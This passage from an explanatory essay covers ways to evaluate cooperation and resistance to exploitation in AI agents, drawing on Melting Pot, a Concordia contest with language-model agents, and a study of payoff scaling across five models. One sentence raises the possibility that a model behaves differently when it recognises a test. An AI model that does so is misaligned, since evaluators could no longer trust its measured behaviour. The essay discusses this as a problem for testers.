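Overall, the shared-reward agents did worse. When trained on the Stag Hunt, or on a game where players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, two of the algorithms did about equally well in training with either kind of reward. But with unfamiliar co-players, the shared-reward agents scored closer to an agent that moved at random. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them.

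Clean Up was the exception, where only the shared-reward agents learned to do significantly better than an agent moving at random, presumably because a selfish agent would harvest berries rather than clean the river. The bots also tended to earn more alongside shared-reward agents. In Chicken, this came with slightly more inequality, probably because not every bot could find a cooperative player to take advantage of.

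Exploitation explains only part of the difference between the two kinds of agent. Leibo and colleagues think some agents also did too little because a shared reward is hard to learn from. Each combination of algorithm, reward and setting had only one training run, so some individual results could be luck.

They conclude that a successful agent will need to balance selfishness and concern for others depending on the circumstances. The results fit that conclusion, since neither kind of reward was best in every setting. But each agent trained in only one setting, so the experiment can't show whether training on both cooperative and competitive games would teach an agent to do this.

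*Melting Pot 2.0* expanded the suite to more than 50 settings and 250 scenarios, most of them with mixed incentives, and added games in which players have different roles. It also reports three training runs per setting instead of one.

### The Concordia contest

Melting Pot's players move around a grid and can't talk to each other. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that negotiate in words. It reports on a 2024 contest in which 25 teams submitted agents. Every agent used the same small language model, Gemma 2 9B, so no team could win by paying for a better one. The teams wrote the program around the model, and this program could store memories, do calculations and process the agent's observations. Another program, the game master, determined the result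 of each action and told the players.

The contest had five settings, and before it began the organisers listed the skills they expected each to require.

| Setting | What the players do | Expected skills |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Talk, then play short games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken | Persuasion, discouraging antisocial behaviour, following conventions, calculation |
| Pub Coordination | Try to meet friends who prefer different pubs, some of which may be closed | Persuasion, coordination, hidden information, social networks |
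| Haggling | Bargain over prices in a fruit market | Negotiation, calculation |
| Labor Collective Action | Strike for higher wages or keep working | Persuasion, discouraging antisocial behaviour, calculation |
| State Formation | Arrange an alliance between two villages threatened by raiders | Persuasion, negotiation |

The teams developed their agents on public versions of these settings. The organisers then tested them in 14 new scenarios with different places, times and co-players. As in Melting Pot, the agents being tested were sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority. Finally, the best agents played one another.

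The agents averaged 0.43 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). Only five did clearly better than the organisers' "rational agent" baseline, and most did about the same or worse. Scores varied widely between scenarios, and the average was close to 0.9 in one.

Agents had the most trouble where the organisers expected them to need persuasion, negotiation, coordination, conventions or the ability to discourage antisocial behaviour. Each of these requirements lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion, while the weakest agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. Smith and colleagues also used a language model to review the records of play, and common failures included losing track of the task and making selfish decisions.

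Five settings are too few to separate these skills reliably. The organisers listed persuasion for every setting except Haggling, so anything else that made Haggling easier would look like an effect of persuasion. The low scores may also be partly due to Gemma, which is an old model and sometimes produced text unrelated to the game.

Several participants said their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the new ones. This suggests that the agents had overfitted to the public scenarios, the problem hidden tests are meant to reveal. However, the contest is a weaker test of whether agents can protect themselves. In most scenarios, an agent could do well only by finding joint gains, and only some of the final scenarios included uncooperative co-players. An agent that cooperated too readily could still have earned a respectable score.

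### Five measures

A single score can hide a serious weakness, so an evaluation of both skills needs several measures. These five cover the main ways in which an agent could fail:

- Joint payoff is the total that the agent and its co-players earn.
- Own payoff is what the agent itself earns. As in Coopetition-Gym, the tester should keep this separate from the agent's training reward, which may count a co-player's gain as its own.
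- Loss to an exploiter is how far the agent falls below the payoff it could have guaranteed itself. To measure it, the tester stops the agent from learning any further and trains a new co-player to earn as much as possible against it.
- Partner choice is how often other players pick the agent when they have alternatives.
- Recovery is how many rounds pass before both players cooperate again after the co-player defects once.

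Leibo and colleagues also use the word "exploiter", but for an agent that trains directly on one of their test scenarios. It learns to do well against the bots, and its score is a rough estimate of the best possible score. An exploiter in the sense used here learns to do well against the agent under test. Its success proves that the agent has a weakness, but if it fails, a better exploiter might still find one.

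As an illustration, the table below gives calculated, not experimental, results for three simple agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far. To measure the two payoffs, each agent plays 100 rounds with a tit-for-tat player and 100 with a player that always defects. The exploiter also plays 100 rounds against each agent, and any agent could guarantee itself 0 in these rounds by always defecting. For partner choice, half of the choosers play tit-for-tat and half are selfish players who know each agent's strategy. All choosers pick the agent that would earn them the most over 100 rounds, breaking ties at random. For recovery, the co-player defects once and cooperates from then on.

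| Measure (illustration) | Always cooperates | Always defects | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint payoff | 300 | 1 | 201 |
| Own payoff | 50 | 1.5 | 99.5 |
| Loss to an exploiter | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Chosen as partner | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Rounds until both cooperate again | 1 | Never | 2 |

The unconditional cooperator has the best joint payoff, is the most popular partner and recovers fastest after a betrayal, but it is the only agent that loses to an exploiter. Its joint payoff is high partly because the constant defector gains more than the cooperator loses. Two-thirds of the players who choose it do so to defect against it. It recovers quickly only because it never reacts to the betrayal. The constant defector is safe from exploiters, but it earns almost nothing and nobody picks it as a partner.

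Tit-for-tat earns the most, though this depends on who else is in the test. Without the constant defector, tit-for-tat and the unconditional cooperator would tie on 100 points. If the tester instead added two more co-players who always cooperate, the constant defector would come first, with 301.5 points to tit-for-tat's 299.5. It would also leave each of those two co-players with a loss of 50 points. A tester should therefore report the results for each kind of co-player separately.

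Whether cooperation recovers after a defection also depends on the co-player, since two tit-for-tat players never recover from a single defection. If an agent is more forgiving than tit-for-tat, the tester has to check that an exploiter can't profit from its forgiveness.

The evaluation should also include games of pure conflict. An agent's own payoff and its loss to an exploiter still matter in those games, but joint payoff and recovery don't apply.

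### When the score reflects something else

The Prisoner's Dilemma appears in many textbooks, so a language model may recognise it and repeat a familiar answer without working out what to do. Some evidence suggests that models pick up cooperative habits from text. *Same Method, Different Task* cites research on Llama-3-8B in which the base model, trained only to predict text, had a stronger tendency to cooperate than the version trained to follow instructions. That research compared one pair of models in one game. A tester can check for such habits by keeping the payoffs the same but changing the story and the names of the moves to unfamiliar ones. It is harder to rule out that a model behaves differently because it recognises a test.

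A model that doesn't consistently pursue its own payoff may also cooperate by accident, because it hasn't noticed that defecting would earn it more. A more capable successor might notice. Some agents in the *Same Method* pilot went bankrupt although they could have taken as much as they needed, which looks like this kind of oversight. Testers can check for it by including decisions that affect only the agent. If it often picks the smaller payoff there, its cooperation elsewhere is weak evidence of goodwill. Automating one side of an exchange, as Yadav and colleagues did, also helps to separate willingness from competence.

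Results can also shift with details of the prompt that shouldn't matter. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested one such detail by multiplying every payoff in a Prisoner's Dilemma by the same number. In theory, this changes nothing, because the unit of a payoff is arbitrary. In the version of the game used so far, the social weight needed for cooperation would still be one third.

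Five models played a total of 10,000 ten-round games, each model against copies of itself. In the prompt, the researchers described a criminal interrogation and told the agents to keep their penalties low. Each player lost 2 points if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one cooperated, that player lost 10 and the other lost nothing. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten different numbers, from 0.01 to 1,000. They used prompts in five languages and told each agent either that it was cooperative or that it was selfish.

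In the table, the persona effect is how much more often a model cooperated as a "cooperative" agent than as a "selfish" one, in percentage points. The small stakes are the two lowest scales, where no penalty is above 1.

| Model | Lowest cooperation at any scale | Highest cooperation at any scale | Persona effect, small stakes | Persona effect, larger stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |
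| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

Grok was the least cooperative of the five models at one scale of stakes and the most cooperative at another, so a ranking based on a single scale could be badly wrong. At small stakes, all five cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish, and Qwen and Grok did so at every scale. The prisoner's dilemma story may be partly responsible, since a suspect who cooperates with the police confesses, but confessing usually counts as defecting in the game. This wouldn't explain why the effect reversed for Claude and Gemini at larger stakes, and Han and colleagues don't identify a cause.

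The experiment does not rule out other explanations. The smallest stakes involve decimals, so the models may have reacted to how the numbers looked rather than how large they were. The effect of scale also varied between languages, but this may be because the Arabic and Chinese prompts were contradictory, listing penalties and then telling the agents to maximise a reward.

Testers can also mistake a model's cooperation rate for reciprocity. The models' moves generally depended more on their own previous moves than on the co-player's. Han and colleagues labelled each game with whichever of four standard strategies it most resembled, but about 95 per cent of the games labelled tit-for-tat didn't exactly match any of the four. To test for reciprocity, a tester should make the co-player cooperate in some games and defect in others, and compare the model's responses. The tester should also repeat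 the games with several scales and wordings and report how much the results vary.

### Finding human co-players

Language models that simulate people are cheap co-players, but they may be too similar to one another. In the *Same Method* pilot, each agent stated how much it would take from a shared pool for each average amount the others might take. Between 92 and 100 per cent of the agents in each model family fell into the same cooperative type. In a test with such a population, an agent that always cooperates would score about as well as one that plays tit-for-tat.

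The pilot can't show how far simulated people differ from real ones, because it contained no social dilemma, its human figures came from a different game, and its agents didn't have varied personalities. Giving them varied personalities might make their behaviour more varied, but Han and colleagues' results show that a model told to be selfish may become more cooperative.

Programs can still play the exploiter, which only has to be good at finding weaknesses and needn't resemble a person. Partner choice and recovery are harder to test with programs because they depend on whom people like and what they will forgive. People may also treat a machine less generously than they treat each other, as Karpus and colleagues found, and a simulated person would have to reproduce that difference. But human studies, such as those with Overcooked, usually involve a few short games, too few to show how people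 treat an agent they have known for months.

Encultured AI, a start-up led by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, planned to involve people on a much larger scale by building a platform where researchers could run safety experiments with the users of a consumer product, who would know about the experiments. The company first thought of paying people to take part, then decided to offer something they would want to use anyway. It considered farming, social media, therapy, education and healthcare before choosing a video game. A game could attract many players, and it could simulate people's bodies and surroundings, which the company wanted AI systems to learn to look after. If an experimental AI spoiled the game for players, that would be a reason not to release the AI into the world.

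Encultured argued that a games company's interests match its players', because people pay for what they find fun. One reader objected that such companies also have an incentive to make their games addictive. If so, the number of people who keep playing would be a poor measure of whether an AI is good for the players. Players may also take risks in a game that they wouldn't take with their own savings.

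Encultured has since moved into healthcare, which had been close to its first choice. It had originally decided against it because privacy rules made data hard to obtain. The company now does business as HealthcareAgents, according to *Andrew Critch*, the Foresight Institute's profile of its chief executive. Patients can hire it to collect their medical records, according to a reply in the discussion of *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*.
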